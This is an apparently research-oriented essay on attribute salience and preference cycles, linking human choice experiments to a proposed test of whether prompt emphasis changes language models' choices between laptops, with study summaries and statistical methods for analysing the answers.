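Fisher (2021), in *A multiattribute attentional drift diffusion model*, tracked the eye movements of 34 hungry students to estimate how much people discount attributes and options they aren't looking at. Each option paired a food the student liked with one they disliked. After 300 choices, the students had to eat at least three bites of both foods from one of the pairs they had chosen. On average, an unattended attribute kept 80% of its value and an unattended option kept 60%. In a second study, Fisher changed people's choices by directing their gaze.

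An η of 0.8 implies that attention has a small effect on the weights. If a person spends half the time looking at each laptop, θ only rescales the comparison, and an attribute that gets a share s of the looking time has its weight multiplied by s + η(1 − s). Suppose all three weights start equal and the person looks only at battery life. Battery life's share of the total weight then rises only from 0.33 to 0.38.

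If the same shift happened to a voter with b = 3, the probability of choosing C over A would fall from 0.73 to 0.67, and the cycle would remain. An analyst would need about 800 answers under each wording for an 80% chance of detecting the change. A battery weight that started at 0.45 would reach 0.51, just enough to break the cycle. An explicit instruction can evidently move weights much further than a change in gaze, but it leaves unclear whether the chooser is attending to the attribute or obeying the instruction.

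The model adds up values, so it is a version of the noise account as long as people divide their attention among the attributes the same way in every pair. If the evidence builds up at a constant average rate, the log-odds of choosing A are proportional to that rate, as in the Bradley-Terry model. But if people look mostly at battery life in one pair and mostly at price in another, the weights differ between pairs, so the model becomes a version of the shifting-weights account and can produce a cycle.

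Researchers still dispute whether looking at an option makes people choose it, because people also tend to look at what they are about to choose. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* cites experiments in which people chose an option more often when visual cues, longer exposure or greater salience drew their attention to it. *A Meta-Analysis On the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2020) treated the question as open and pooled 18 articles to address it. A later analysis, *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (2022), calls the evidence "mixed and highly contended". The experiments it covers manipulate attention to whole options, so even a firm answer would not show how much emphasizing an attribute changes its weight.

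### A cycle made from missing information

In the closest human precedent for the laptop test, Kivetz and Simonson (2000, *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice*) described three portable computers and left out one attribute of each.

| Computer | Speed | Memory | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | not given | 12 MB | 8 hours |
| B | 166 MHz | not given | 3 hours |
| C | 100 MHz | 24 MB | not given |

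For any two of these computers, only one attribute is described for both. For A and B it is battery life, and A's is better. For B and C it is speed, and B's is better. For C and A it is memory, and C's is better. Kivetz and Simonson expected people to give extra weight to the shared attribute, as judges do in the scholarship example, and so to choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

Each person made all three choices for one type of product, with unrelated questions in between. The predicted cycle appeared in 26 of 94 people for computers (28%), 20 of 142 for yogurt (14%) and 16 of 131 for cordless phones (12%). The reverse cycle appeared in one person for computers, one for cordless phones and nobody for yogurt.

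Kivetz and Simonson compared the rate of each predicted cycle with the rate of its reverse, because coin flips would produce both equally often. This is a good benchmark for a chooser who is guessing or nearly indifferent. Coin flips would produce the predicted cycle in 12.5% of people, so the yogurt and phone rates look unremarkable on their own. But if both directions were equally likely, at least 16 of the 17 phone cycles would run in the predicted direction only about once in 7,000 experiments.

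The phone result is less reliable if people have clear rankings and make occasional errors. Suppose everyone ranks the phones A, B, C and errs on 18% of choices. About 12% of people would then show the predicted cycle, and about 3%, or three or four people, would show the reverse. Kivetz and Simonson found one person with the reverse cycle, and chance could explain that difference. Errors of this kind cannot explain the result for computers. If everyone has a consistent ranking and errs equally often in every pair, the predicted cycle can appear in at most 15% of people, whatever the error rate.

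Kivetz and Simonson also asked separate groups about each pair, so that nobody could remember an earlier choice. For computers, A won 62% of the choices against B, B won 64% against C, and C won 79% against A. The majorities were similar for yogurt, phones, health clubs and political candidates. In every category, the three proportions added up to between 1.94 and 2.05. A mixture of people with different but consistent rankings could have produced totals this close to 2, so the cycles in individual people's choices are stronger evidence.

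People's reasons help explain the pattern. In written explanations, 115 people cited an attribute as a reason for their choice in 59% of cases when both options had a value for it, and in 40% when only one did. They counted a missing value against an option in 20% of cases when that option was worse on the shared attribute, but in 10% when it was better. People seem to have leaned towards one option because of the shared attribute and then found reasons to excuse its missing value.

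Kivetz and Simonson tested whether the cycle arose because different pairs gave people different information, leading them to guess the missing values differently. They showed everyone all three products before announcing that one was out of stock. The cycle remained, with majorities of 63% to 68% in every pair for both computers and yogurt.

Filling in the blanks with typical values (140 MHz for A, 16 MB for B and 6 hours for C) reversed the cycle. Each computer now beat one rival on two of the three attributes and lost to the other, as with the three laptops. In new groups of more than 100 people, 64% chose B over A, 70% chose C over B and 62% chose A over C, as majority rule predicts. Again, different people answered each question, so the result doesn't show that any one person counted attributes.

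In the laptop test, hiding a different attribute in each pair can create a cycle in a chooser with a single scale. Suppose the prompt omits price for A against B, speed for B against C, and battery for C against A. On the two remaining attributes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 5 points to 3. If each remaining attribute has a weight of one half and the slope is 3, each of these choices has a probability of 0.95. The log-odds sum is 9, three times as large as under voting with b = 3, even though the chooser has no separate criteria. Each attribute must therefore be hidden in all three pairs or in none.

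### Thinking about importance beforehand

Kivetz and Simonson expected missing information to affect people less if they first considered what mattered to them. They asked 150 people to rate the importance of each attribute before choosing. For computers, the share choosing B over C fell from 64% to 43%, which removed the majority cycle. For yogurt, the share choosing C over A fell from 70% to 50%, but the share choosing B over C rose from 69% to 80%.

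For yogurt, the log-odds sum was 2.1 without the ratings and 2.2 with them, so the ratings seem to have changed which attributes people favoured without weakening the circular part of their choices. For computers, the sum fell from 2.4 to 1.5, but that drop is only slightly larger than its standard error. Both sums come from pooled answers, so we can't infer much about any one person from them.

People who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking also showed a weaker pattern. Kivetz and Simonson estimated the rate of cycles by multiplying the three proportions. For yogurt, this gave 17% for high scorers and 41% for low scorers. The method assumes that the three choices are independent, and it probably overstates the rates. Across all the yogurt participants it gave 29%, about twice the 14% found when the same people made all three choices. Kivetz and Simonson think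 the second figure was lower partly because people remembered their earlier choices and tried to be consistent.

The effect of a shared attribute can also outlast the choice itself. In another experiment, 348 people made two choices in which the same attribute was the only shared one, then chose between two fully described products. The attribute that had been shared earlier swung the final choice by 26 percentage points for yogurt and 15 for computers. When other tasks filled about ten minutes in between, the swings were 23 and 12 points, though the 12-point swing was not statistically significant. The final products were the same for everyone, so this is good evidence that attention to an attribute can change its weight without any instruction to use it. An experimenter who emphasises battery and then price to the same person may therefore measure a mixture of the two effects.

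### Changing the layout and splitting an attribute

A display can affect how people combine attributes as well as how much weight they give each one. In *The majority rule in individual decision making*, Zhang, Xiao and Hsee (2006) found that people were more likely to choose the option that was better on most of the available cues, which could be attributes or advisers' opinions, when the task encouraged them to compare options one cue at a time rather than form an overall view of each option. Both the layout of the information and the way people gave their answers made a difference. This supports Tversky's suggestion about layout. It also means a new layout could weaken a cycle by discouraging people from counting the cues on which each option is better, even if every weight stays the same.

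Layout doesn't always matter, however. When Kivetz and Simonson replaced their table with sentences describing each computer, attributes were harder to compare and the gaps were harder to notice, but the cycles were about as strong as before. A display can also emphasize an attribute without telling anyone to focus on it. *Salient nutrition labels increase the integration of health attributes in food decision-making* concerns labels that do this for health information on food.

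Zhang and colleagues also changed which option was ahead on most cues by splitting one cue into several or grouping several into one. People's choices followed the new majority. If a description of the laptops splits battery life into video playback, web browsing and standby time, A is ahead of C on three lines and behind on two. If it merges price and speed into a single rating for value, A and C are each ahead on one line.

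People tend to give an attribute more total weight when it is divided into parts, which decision analysts call splitting bias. So although the move towards A looks like direct evidence of voting, a single scale with extra weight on battery life can also explain it. Similarly, dividing one event in a gamble into two with the same payoff makes that payoff more influential. Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel (2022), in *Attention and salience in preference reversals*, note that some researchers attribute much of the apparent support for salience theory to this effect.

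A shift towards A after a split therefore fits both accounts, and only the size of the shift in each pair can distinguish them, as in the earlier example with two battery lines.

### When attention changes valuations but not choices

Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel tested an attention-based explanation of preference reversal, a well-known inconsistency. People often choose a fairly safe lottery over a long shot, then put a higher price on the long shot. One explanation from salience theory is that people price each lottery on its own, so the long shot's large prize stands out too much. If so, showing people the other lottery while they price each one should make the prize stand out less and reduce reversals.

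Showing people both lotteries while they set prices did not reduce preference reversals. In an online experiment with 256 people, those who chose the safer lottery still priced the long shot higher 70% of the time when they saw both lotteries, compared with 67% when they saw only one. In a laboratory experiment with 64 people, the rates were 63% and 60%. The average price of the long shot also hardly changed, at 6.52 units with the other lottery visible and 6.44 without it.

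The laboratory experiment also tracked people's eyes. While pricing one lottery, they looked at the other only about twice on average. When they were pricing a long shot, each look at the safer lottery was associated with a price 0.03 to 0.04 units lower, or about 1% lower for two looks. This is a correlation, because people chose how often to look. These looks were also associated with fewer reversals. But looking at the long shot while pricing the safer lottery may have had the opposite effect, and the two together had no clear effect on the reversal rate.

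The experiment included the pair of lotteries that Bordalo and colleagues had used to support their theory, a 31% chance of 16 and a 97% chance of 4. They had found that people priced a lottery lower immediately after seeing it beside the other. Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel found no such difference when both lotteries were on the screen. The methods differ enough that the original result may have another cause.

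When choosing, people also moved their eyes more often between the two payoffs with the least salient difference (0.75 times on average) than between the two with the most salient difference (0.61 times). Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel suggest that close payoffs take more effort to compare. If so, a person may look longer at an attribute because the options are nearly equal on it, so looking time alone is a poor measure of what drives the choice.

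Changing the task may shift attention more than adding a second lottery does. In an earlier eye-tracking study, *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel (2021) compared pricing lotteries in money with a non-monetary way of evaluating them and found a significant shift in attention.

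## Writing prompts that emphasise, reframe or hide an attribute

Experimenters can't direct a language model's gaze, so they have to make battery life stand out through the wording of the prompt, which may change other things too. The table shows ways to describe laptop A, from the gentlest to the strongest. The order is approximate because the evidence for each comes from different models and tasks.

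| Manipulation | Sample wording for laptop A |
|---|---|
| None | Price $1,100. Speed rating 80. Battery life 12 hours. |
| Position and capitals | BATTERY LIFE 12 HOURS. Price $1,100. Speed rating 80. |
| Repetition | Battery life 12 hours. Price $1,100. Speed rating 80. Battery life 12 hours. |
| Added detail | Price $1,100. Speed rating 80. Battery life 12 hours, enough for a long flight. |
| Reframed scale | Price $1,100. Speed rating 80. Battery life 720 minutes. |
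| Splitting | Price $1,100. Speed rating 80. Video playback 12 hours. Web browsing 12 hours. |
| Explicit priority | Battery life matters most to the user. Price $1,100. Speed rating 80. Battery life 12 hours. |
| Hiding | Price $1,100. Speed rating 80. Battery life 10 hours. (The same for every laptop.) |

Both laptops in a pair need the same treatment, and every prompt needs one version for price and another for speed. The priority sentence should appear once, before the two descriptions.

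### From capital letters to stated priorities

Writers tend to put important things first and use capitals for warnings, so a model trained on their text may take either as a sign of importance. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, tested capitals on 13 models by changing only the case of the text. In Qwen2.5-7B, capitalising the words that contained the correct answer raised the share of the model's internal attention they received by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points when the rest of the text was in lower case. Alternating capitals and small letters raised attention more, by up to 2.8 points, but lowered accuracy, so more attention to a phrase doesn't guarantee that the model uses it better.

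The gain in accuracy may also overstate how much capitals would affect a choice between laptops, because capitalising the correct answer reveals it, while capitalising the battery life of both laptops favours neither. Capitals also had little effect on the two text-only reasoning models that Dillitzer and colleagues tested, usually changing accuracy by less than half a point.

The order of words within a description can matter more. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 rewrote the title of a desk pad to appeal to AI shoppers, moving "non-slip" and "waterproof" nearer the front and adding "large". The desk pad's market share then rose by 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was the shopper, about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4, and a non-significant 2 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, three quarters of the combinations of product and model showed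 no significant change after such rewrites.

The order of the two laptops still needs balancing in recent models, separately from the order of their attributes. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), swapping the two options changed the winner in nearly half of the decisive pairs for Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, while GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemma4-31B were almost unaffected.

Adding detail about an attribute seems to emphasise it more strongly than typography does. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 pairs of hotel rooms to choose between and worked out from the choices how much each feature was worth. Llama 3.3 70B's choices implied a value of HK$1,874 for access to the hotel club when the prompt mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, and HK$864 when it mentioned only the access.

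But a club that serves breakfast is worth more than one the reader knows nothing about, so part of that difference may be a reasonable response to information. "Enough for a long flight" has the same problem, because it implies that 12 hours passes a useful threshold, which might make 8 hours look inadequate. Exact repetition is the cleaner manipulation because it adds no facts, although a model might take it for a copying error.

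Reframing restates the same fact on another scale. One example in *Alignment Revisited* (2025) takes a treatment programme that saves 100 people and describes it in terms of losses. For the laptops, an analyst could state how many hours each battery falls short of a 14-hour day: 2 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C. The gap between A and B is still two hours, but B's shortfall is twice A's. Under the salience formula described earlier, this raises the salience of A's battery life against B's from 0.04 to 0.20.

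With this frame, a chooser with a single scale who responds to proportions would see a wider gap, so the prompt would combine emphasis with stretching, and the two have different predictions. Minutes are safer because they keep the ratio at 12 to 10, but a model that reacts to raw numbers might still treat 120 minutes as a larger gap than 2 hours. Another version with the price in cents would show whether large numbers have this effect on any attribute.

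Splitting battery life into two lines changes the number of lines as well as salience, and it may raise the attribute's total weight, as it does in people. The comparison prompt should give the same facts on one line: "Battery life 12 hours for video playback and web browsing." Another useful check is to split an attribute on which the laptops are identical, such as a two-year warranty on parts and labour, because any change in the choices then comes from the extra line.

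An explicit priority differs from other kinds of emphasis because it changes the task. A model told that battery life matters most is choosing for someone with that preference, so it should give battery life more weight. But it may stop considering price and speed altogether.

### Three ways to hide battery life

An analyst can delete battery life from the prompt, write "Battery life: not disclosed" for both laptops, or give both the same battery life. The first two options still allow the model to guess each laptop's battery life.

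Suppose the prompt omits battery life and the model assumes that more expensive laptops have better batteries. It would guess battery scores of 3 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. With equal weights on all three attributes, a chooser with a single scale would then take A over B with probability 0.73, instead of the 0.18 predicted for a hidden battery. It would take B over C with probability 0.12 and C over A with probability 0.73.

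A voter with the same guesses would choose A over B with probability 0.73, B over C with probability 0.27 and C over A with probability 0.73. The accounts' predictions were supposed to differ most on the first two pairs, but once the model guesses, they are the same for one pair and differ by only 0.15 for the other.

"Not disclosed" encourages guessing even more openly and raises the suspicion that the seller is hiding something. It also draws attention to the attribute it is meant to remove. Shoppers studied by Kivetz and Simonson cited missing values as reasons for their choices, and a model trained on human writing may do the same.

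Giving both laptops 10 hours avoids these guesses and keeps the prompt's length and layout. Because the difference in battery life is zero, battery favours neither laptop as a separate criterion and adds the same amount to both on a single scale. The drawback is that two of the three laptops no longer have their original battery life, and the level chosen could matter if attributes interact. For example, if 8 hours is too short for the user, speed may seem less important. Repeating the prompt with 8 hours for both, and again with 12, would show whether the level affects the choice.

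Freedman and Toni (2026) used both deletion and equal values in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. Their models chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software packages, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Sometimes a model named one attribute as decisive when its earlier choices pointed to another. In those cases, deleting the attribute that the earlier choices pointed to changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, and setting it to medium for both options did so 59.6% of the time. These rates are almost identical, but they don't show whether the two methods changed the same choices, and a model's guess about a deleted value can also push its choice in the direction the analyst expects. Equal values remain the better default for the laptops, with deletion as a comparison.

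### How far prompts move the weights

The clearest measurements come from the main experiment by Allouah and colleagues, who showed AI shoppers a page of eight products and randomised the positions, prices, customer ratings, review counts and badges. Each model made nearly 4,000 choices under each prompt, and the researchers used these to estimate how strongly each feature affected the model's choices.

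They compared three prompts. The default asked for a good product for a typical person. Another added an instruction to ignore the products' positions. The third repeated that instruction and added one more sentence: "The user is price sensitive." The table gives the size of the coefficients for customer rating and for the logarithm of price. (The price coefficients are negative, since a higher price makes a product less likely to be chosen.)

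| Model | Feature | Default | Ignore position | Ignore position, price-sensitive user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Rating | 4.9 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Price | 1.7 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Rating | 7.9 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Price | 1.6 | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rating | 5.7 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Price | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.6 |

The last two columns isolate the effect of the sentence about price. Without it, a 10% price cut added 0.19 to Claude Sonnet 4's log-odds of choosing a product, and an extra tenth of a star added 0.58. With it, the figures were 0.59 and 0.21. This shift in weight from rating to price is what the laptop predictions assume. The weight of price relative to rating rose by a factor of about 9 for Claude Sonnet 4, 11 for GPT-4.1 and 13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results were similar when the models received the products as a text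 list with no images.

The instruction to ignore position (middle column) also listed the title, price, ratings, number of reviews "and perhaps tags" as things to consider. With this instruction, the weight of the review count rose in all three models, the weight of the rating rose clearly in two, and a badge reading "Overall Pick" lost influence in all three. The instruction was meant to remove one bias, but it apparently also emphasised some attributes and played down others. Every prompt in the laptop test should therefore name all three attributes or none, except where the emphasis is deliberate.

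A ninefold increase in price's weight is more than the test needs. If the laptops' three attributes start with equal weights, this increase would raise price's share of the total weight from a third to 0.82. Voting would then predict a probability of 0.87 for B over A and 0.92 for the other two preferences, while a single scale would predict 0.99 and 0.90. The two accounts still differ on which preference is weakest, but the gaps between the probabilities are smaller than when price's share is 0.6, so the analyst would need more answers to detect them.

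Some instructions emphasise one attribute so strongly that the model's choices can't help distinguish between accounts of preference cycles. When Reusens and colleagues described the user as a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the cheaper room every time, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in more than 95% of pairs. Every account predicts the same choices for a model that looks only at price.

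A milder instruction may be less useful than expected for getting a partial shift in preference. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested short user profiles on six models, such as "The user is on a tight budget" and "The user values highly-rated products." Once a profile mentioned a preference, that preference dominated the choices and the other attributes lost most of their influence. An analyst could try "Battery life matters slightly more to the user than price or speed", but capitals or repetition may work better.

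Stating an exact weight in the prompt, for example that battery life counts for 60% of the decision, would give the model a formula for a single overall score. The prompt would then create the kind of scoring that the test is meant to detect.

Cherep and colleagues also found that one attribute can far outweigh the others without any instruction. They gave 17 models pairs of products from an online shop, with ratings no more than 10 points apart on a 100-point scale. Having the higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 47 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 62 for GPT-5 and 81 for o4 Mini. Among 30 people who judged the same pairs, the effect was 5 percentage points and not statistically significant.

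In new pairs with equal ratings, price became the main influence on most models' choices. The advantage of being cheaper rose from 15 to 83 points for o3 and from 30 to 93 for Llama 4 Maverick. Customer ratings would therefore be a poor attribute to use for the laptops, because a voting cycle needs every attribute to have less than half of the weight.

In a further experiment, price had only a modest effect on the choice even when one product cost twice as much as the other. Cherep and colleagues conclude that models respond to small differences in a nearly binary way. A model that treats each criterion as a vote would behave like this, but so would one that uses a single scale on which large differences level off. The experiment did not test for cycles.

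Freedman and Toni's results suggest the opposite. A weighted sum of the attribute differences, fitted to earlier choices, predicted 80.4% of new ones. An equally weighted sum was 11 points less accurate, and counting the attributes on which each option was better was 17 points less accurate. So adding was more accurate than counting when neither rule had fitted weights. Freedman and Toni did not report how accurate a weighted vote was, and that is the rule that matters for the laptops.

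The same prompt can affect models very differently. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked three small models to check claims against a set of sentences, using prompts that drew attention to different kinds of evidence. With a prompt that stressed evidence against the claim, Mistral-7B correctly rejected 30% of false claims, up from 11%. It also accepted only 38% of true claims, down from 71%, so it had become more likely to reject claims in general. Qwen3-4B barely changed, and SmolLM2-1.7B rejected no false claims under any of the prompts.

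Emphasis can also have the opposite of its intended effect. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, a prompt that stressed whether one sentence follows from another made Mistral-7B slightly less likely to answer that it does. They wrote only a few prompts by hand, and they note that paraphrases are needed to separate the effect of emphasis from the effect of particular words. Four or more wordings of each laptop prompt would do this.

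### Where the comparison with people breaks down

One theory from the human experiments is that emphasis works because people have limited attention and give more weight to whatever they look at. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, attention is instead a calculation that combines information from different tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each of many "attention heads" gives weights to the tokens so far. The weights in one head add up to 1, but the heads work side by side in every layer and together cover the whole prompt, so reading the price does not stop the model from reading the battery life. Fisher's estimate that people discount an unattended attribute by a fifth therefore has no direct counterpart in a language model.

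Cherep and colleagues report that their shopping agents showed many of the same biases as people, without the mental limits that usually explain those biases. They suggest looking for the cause in training data and reward signals instead.

Sham emphasis is a useful control because it doesn't depend on any theory of attention. Every laptop description gets an extra line, "Warranty 2 years", and the sham prompt puts that line first and in capitals. The warranty is the same for every laptop, so none of the accounts predicts a change. If the cycle weakens anyway, the formatting has affected the choices in some general way, perhaps by making the model more careful or more erratic.

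A variant of this test emphasises a detail that differs between the options but should not affect the choice. Freedman and Toni replaced one attribute of their drugs with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. Models named the irrelevant attribute as decisive in at most 0.3% of cases, and it was the main influence, according to the fitted weights, in at most 1.6%. If writing a laptop's label border in capitals made the model start choosing by it, the model would be giving weight to whatever the prompt emphasised, relevant or not.

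#### Emphasis as a request

A model may also interpret emphasis as a statement of what the user wants. Someone who types BATTERY LIFE in capitals probably cares about it, so a helpful assistant should give it more weight. If the weight shifts for this reason, the result is little evidence about salience.

The simplest control is a note that the formatting is accidental, such as "The capital letters come from the shop's database and have no meaning." If the shift disappears, the model had probably treated the capitals as a message. If it remains, the result is harder to interpret, because models often fail to ignore something when asked to. When Allouah and colleagues told models to ignore position, the coefficient for being in the top row fell only from 1.25 to 1.04 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 1.08 to 0.98 for GPT-4.1.

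Changing the source of the emphasis may work better. AI shoppers respond to the source of a message. In the same experiment, a "Sponsored" badge lowered a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 8% and 9%, while the "Overall Pick" badge, the shop's endorsement, raised it to between 20% and 43%. An analyst could attribute the capitals to the seller in one prompt and to the user in another. A larger effect for the user's capitals would suggest that some of the shift is compliance.

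The comparison between voting and a single scale still works if the model obeys the prompt by giving battery life more weight. The model has to combine battery life with price and speed, and the strength of its preference for A over C shows how it does so. The comparison fails only if the model obeys by ignoring price and speed.

#### Reasoning and recognition

A model that reasons before answering may assign points to each laptop and add them up, which gives it a single scale made up for that prompt. It might instead write that A wins on two of the three attributes and choose A. Even a model that adds up points when it reasons might pick the laptop that wins on most attributes when it answers immediately. The analyst should therefore run every prompt with reasoning on and off, and treat the two settings as separate models with their own baselines.

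Reasoning does not reliably make a model's choices fit a fixed weighted sum. Freedman and Toni tested four families of models on three topics, with and without reasoning. The weights they fitted predicted the choices better with reasoning in only three of the 12 comparisons. If a model's reasoning draws on different considerations each time, as the turn-taking version implies, its choices would be harder to predict from fixed weights. More random errors would have the same effect.

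Asking the model which attribute decided its choice cannot replace the test. The attribute that models named matched the one inferred from their choices 61% of the time. Where the two differed, equalising the options on the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59.6% of cases, compared with 30.6% for the attribute the model had named.

The model may also recognise the puzzle, because Condorcet's paradox is a textbook example and options with scores such as (3,1,2) and (2,3,1) resemble it. It may then adjust its answers to fit a consistent ranking or to match the textbook example. Describing the laptops in hours and dollars hides the pattern better than scores do, and using a separate conversation for each choice prevents the model from seeing all three laptops together.

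Using an unfamiliar product is a stronger check on whether a cycle comes from a remembered example. Freedman and Toni wrote each of their problems in three versions, so the same profile could describe a drug, a policy or a piece of software. An analyst could similarly replace the laptops with irrigation pumps. Pump A runs for 12 hours on a tank of fuel, costs $1,100 and moves 80 litres a minute, and the other two pumps use the numbers from laptops B and C. A cycle that appears for both products is unlikely to come from memory. If it appears only for laptops, the model may have recognised the example, but it may also weigh the attributes of a pump differently, so the analyst would have to estimate those weights before drawing a conclusion.

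### Checking that the weights moved

A prompt can test the accounts only if it changes the weights the model gives to the attributes. The manipulation check therefore measures these weights under each prompt, using pairs of laptops other than those in the cycle.

Three levels each of battery life, price and speed give 27 different laptops and 351 pairs. In 162 of these pairs, each laptop is better than the other on at least one attribute. Six of these pairs come from the original trio and the second trio (D, E and F), which leaves 156 for estimating the weights. The model answers these 156 under the ordinary prompt and under each manipulated one, with the order of the laptops balanced.

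The analyst then fits two models, each with three coefficients, to the answers under each prompt. In the voting model, each attribute adds its coefficient to the log-odds of choosing the laptop that is better on that attribute, however large the difference. In the single-scale model, each attribute adds its coefficient once for each step of difference. Either model can also include a term for being listed first.

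Suppose that, with battery life emphasised, the voting model's coefficients are 1.8 for battery and 0.6 each for price and speed. The predictions for the original trio follow by addition:

- A over B: 1.8 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8, a probability of 0.86
- B over C: 1.8 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1.8, a probability of 0.86
- A over C: 1.8 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6, a probability of 0.65

These predictions match the earlier ones for a battery weight of 0.6, but every number now comes from other pairs, so nothing can be adjusted after the language model answers about A, B and C. The single-scale model's predictions for the same trio come from its own coefficients and can't be adjusted afterwards either.

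The check also matters when a cycle persists despite the emphasis, because the cycle is evidence against voting only if battery's share of the total weight has risen above one half.

Both the shares and the total matter, because the coefficients measure each attribute's influence relative to noise. A prompt that only makes the model more consistent will raise all three coefficients by the same proportion and leave the shares unchanged. Monetary values can't replace these figures. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures a marketing cue by the price increase it can offset, cautions that the result also depends on how sensitive the model is to price. In Reusens and colleagues' results, the value that Gemini 3.1 Pro placed on club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562 when the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything. Most of that increase probably occurred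 because the model became less sensitive to price.

The analyst should collect the answers for the check and for the cycle at the same time and from the same version of the model. During Allouah and colleagues' study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, and the model went from slightly avoiding the top row to clearly favouring it. Weights estimated before such an update may be useless for predicting choices after it.

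### Whether anyone has run the full test

No published study appears to have changed the salience of an attribute and compared a language model's preference cycles before and after. The shopping studies change attribute weights substantially but do not look for cycles. Freedman and Toni hide attributes and compare rules for combining them, but they do not test for cycles either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses the log-odds sum, but in a loss function that penalises a model when the sum is not zero.

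The closest work is *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, which fits several rankings to each model's choices but never emphasises or hides an attribute. To check that the fitted rankings are real, the researchers propose analysing the topics in the models' written reasoning or examining the models' internal activity.

Emphasising one attribute in a prompt could also test whether fitted rankings reflect separate criteria. In the human answers to the runaway-car questions, one fitted ranking favoured saving children and pregnant women and had 59% of the weight, while another favoured saving doctors and executives and had 26%. If a language model's answers split in a similar way, and the split reflects separate criteria, then a prompt that emphasises people's occupations should shift weight to the second ranking without changing the order within any ranking.

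## Analysing the choices and reading the result

After collecting the answers, the analyst has to establish that the cycle is real, check whether each emphasis changes it as predicted, and see which account fits the data. In an invented example, a language model chooses between the laptops under six prompts: an ordinary one, three that each emphasise one attribute, a sham one that emphasises the warranty, and one that doubles the differences in battery life. Each prompt has eight wordings. The model answers 100 times for each pair and wording, 50 times in each order, for a total of 14,400 answers.

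### One wording at a time

The first step is to estimate the three choice probabilities separately for every prompt and wording, because pooling the answers can create a cycle or hide one. These are the invented results for the ordinary prompt, as choices out of 100.

| Wording | A over B | B over C | C over A | Log-odds sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 70 | 63 | 2.04 |
| 2 | 76 | 68 | 74 | 2.95 |
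| 3 | 58 | 63 | 66 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 69 | 73 | 60 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 55 | 64 | 59 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 78 | 74 | 75 | 3.41 |
| 7 | 65 | 57 | 67 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 72 | 71 | 47 | 1.72 |

Seven of the eight wordings show the forward cycle. Under wording 8 the majority choices follow the ranking A, B, C, but the log-odds sum is still well above zero.

The invented model has no position bias, so each count adds up the answers from both orders. With a real model, a strong bias makes the average of the two orders less precise. In the earlier example, where being listed first added 2 to the log-odds, the analyst would need about 2.7 times as many answers as with an unbiased model for the same precision.

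### Forward cycles, reverse cycles and the log-odds sum

The second step compares forward cycles with reverse ones, as Kivetz and Simonson did with shoppers. Suppose a model makes each choice in the forward cycle 62% of the time. If it answers each of the three questions once, the probability of a forward cycle is 0.62³, or 24%, and the probability of a reverse cycle is 0.38³, or 5.5%.

The log-odds sum, the third step, measures the same imbalance more precisely, because it uses every answer and not only those in rounds that happen to form a cycle. Its standard error is

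√[1/(n·p₁(1 − p₁)) + 1/(n·p₂(1 − p₂)) + 1/(n·p₃(1 − p₃))],

where n is the number of answers per pair and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three probabilities. At 0.62 in each pair, the log-odds are 0.49 and the sum is 1.47. With 100 answers per pair the standard error is 0.36, so the sum is about four standard errors above zero. An analyst who only counted cycles would need about three quarters more answers for the same precision.

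The formula also gives the sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a sum at the usual 5% significance level, the analyst needs a standard error no larger than the sum divided by 2.8. For a sum of 0.5, the limit is 0.18. The probabilities would be about 0.54, so the standard error is roughly √(12.1/n), and the analyst needs about 380 answers per pair. For a sum of 1.47, about 46 answers per pair are enough.

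With a sum of 0.5, the forward cycle is 1.65 times as common as the reverse. The analyst should decide in advance whether an effect that small is of interest, because a negative result from too small a sample can't rule it out. For example, a sum of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.36 is compatible with either no cycle or a moderate one.

### When the answers hardly vary

If A beats B in all 100 answers, the estimated log-odds are infinite. A common fix is to add half an answer to each side, giving 100.5 to 0.5. The log-odds are then 5.3, with a standard error of 1.4. If the other two pairs are just as one-sided, the three log-odds sum to 15.9, with a standard error of 2.5. The cycle is clear, but its strength is unknown. The problem is worse when one attribute is emphasised, because whether A over C is the weakest preference may depend on one or two stray answers.

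The best solution is to use token probabilities where available, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* does. The only remaining uncertainty then comes from differences between wordings.

A higher temperature can help if the model answers with a single token and does not reason first. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves the log-odds between the two labels, and therefore the log-odds sum. A sum of zero stays at zero, so the change cannot create a cycle. If neither method is available, each wording yields one pattern of choices instead of three probabilities, and the analyst can count how many wordings give the forward cycle and how many the reverse.

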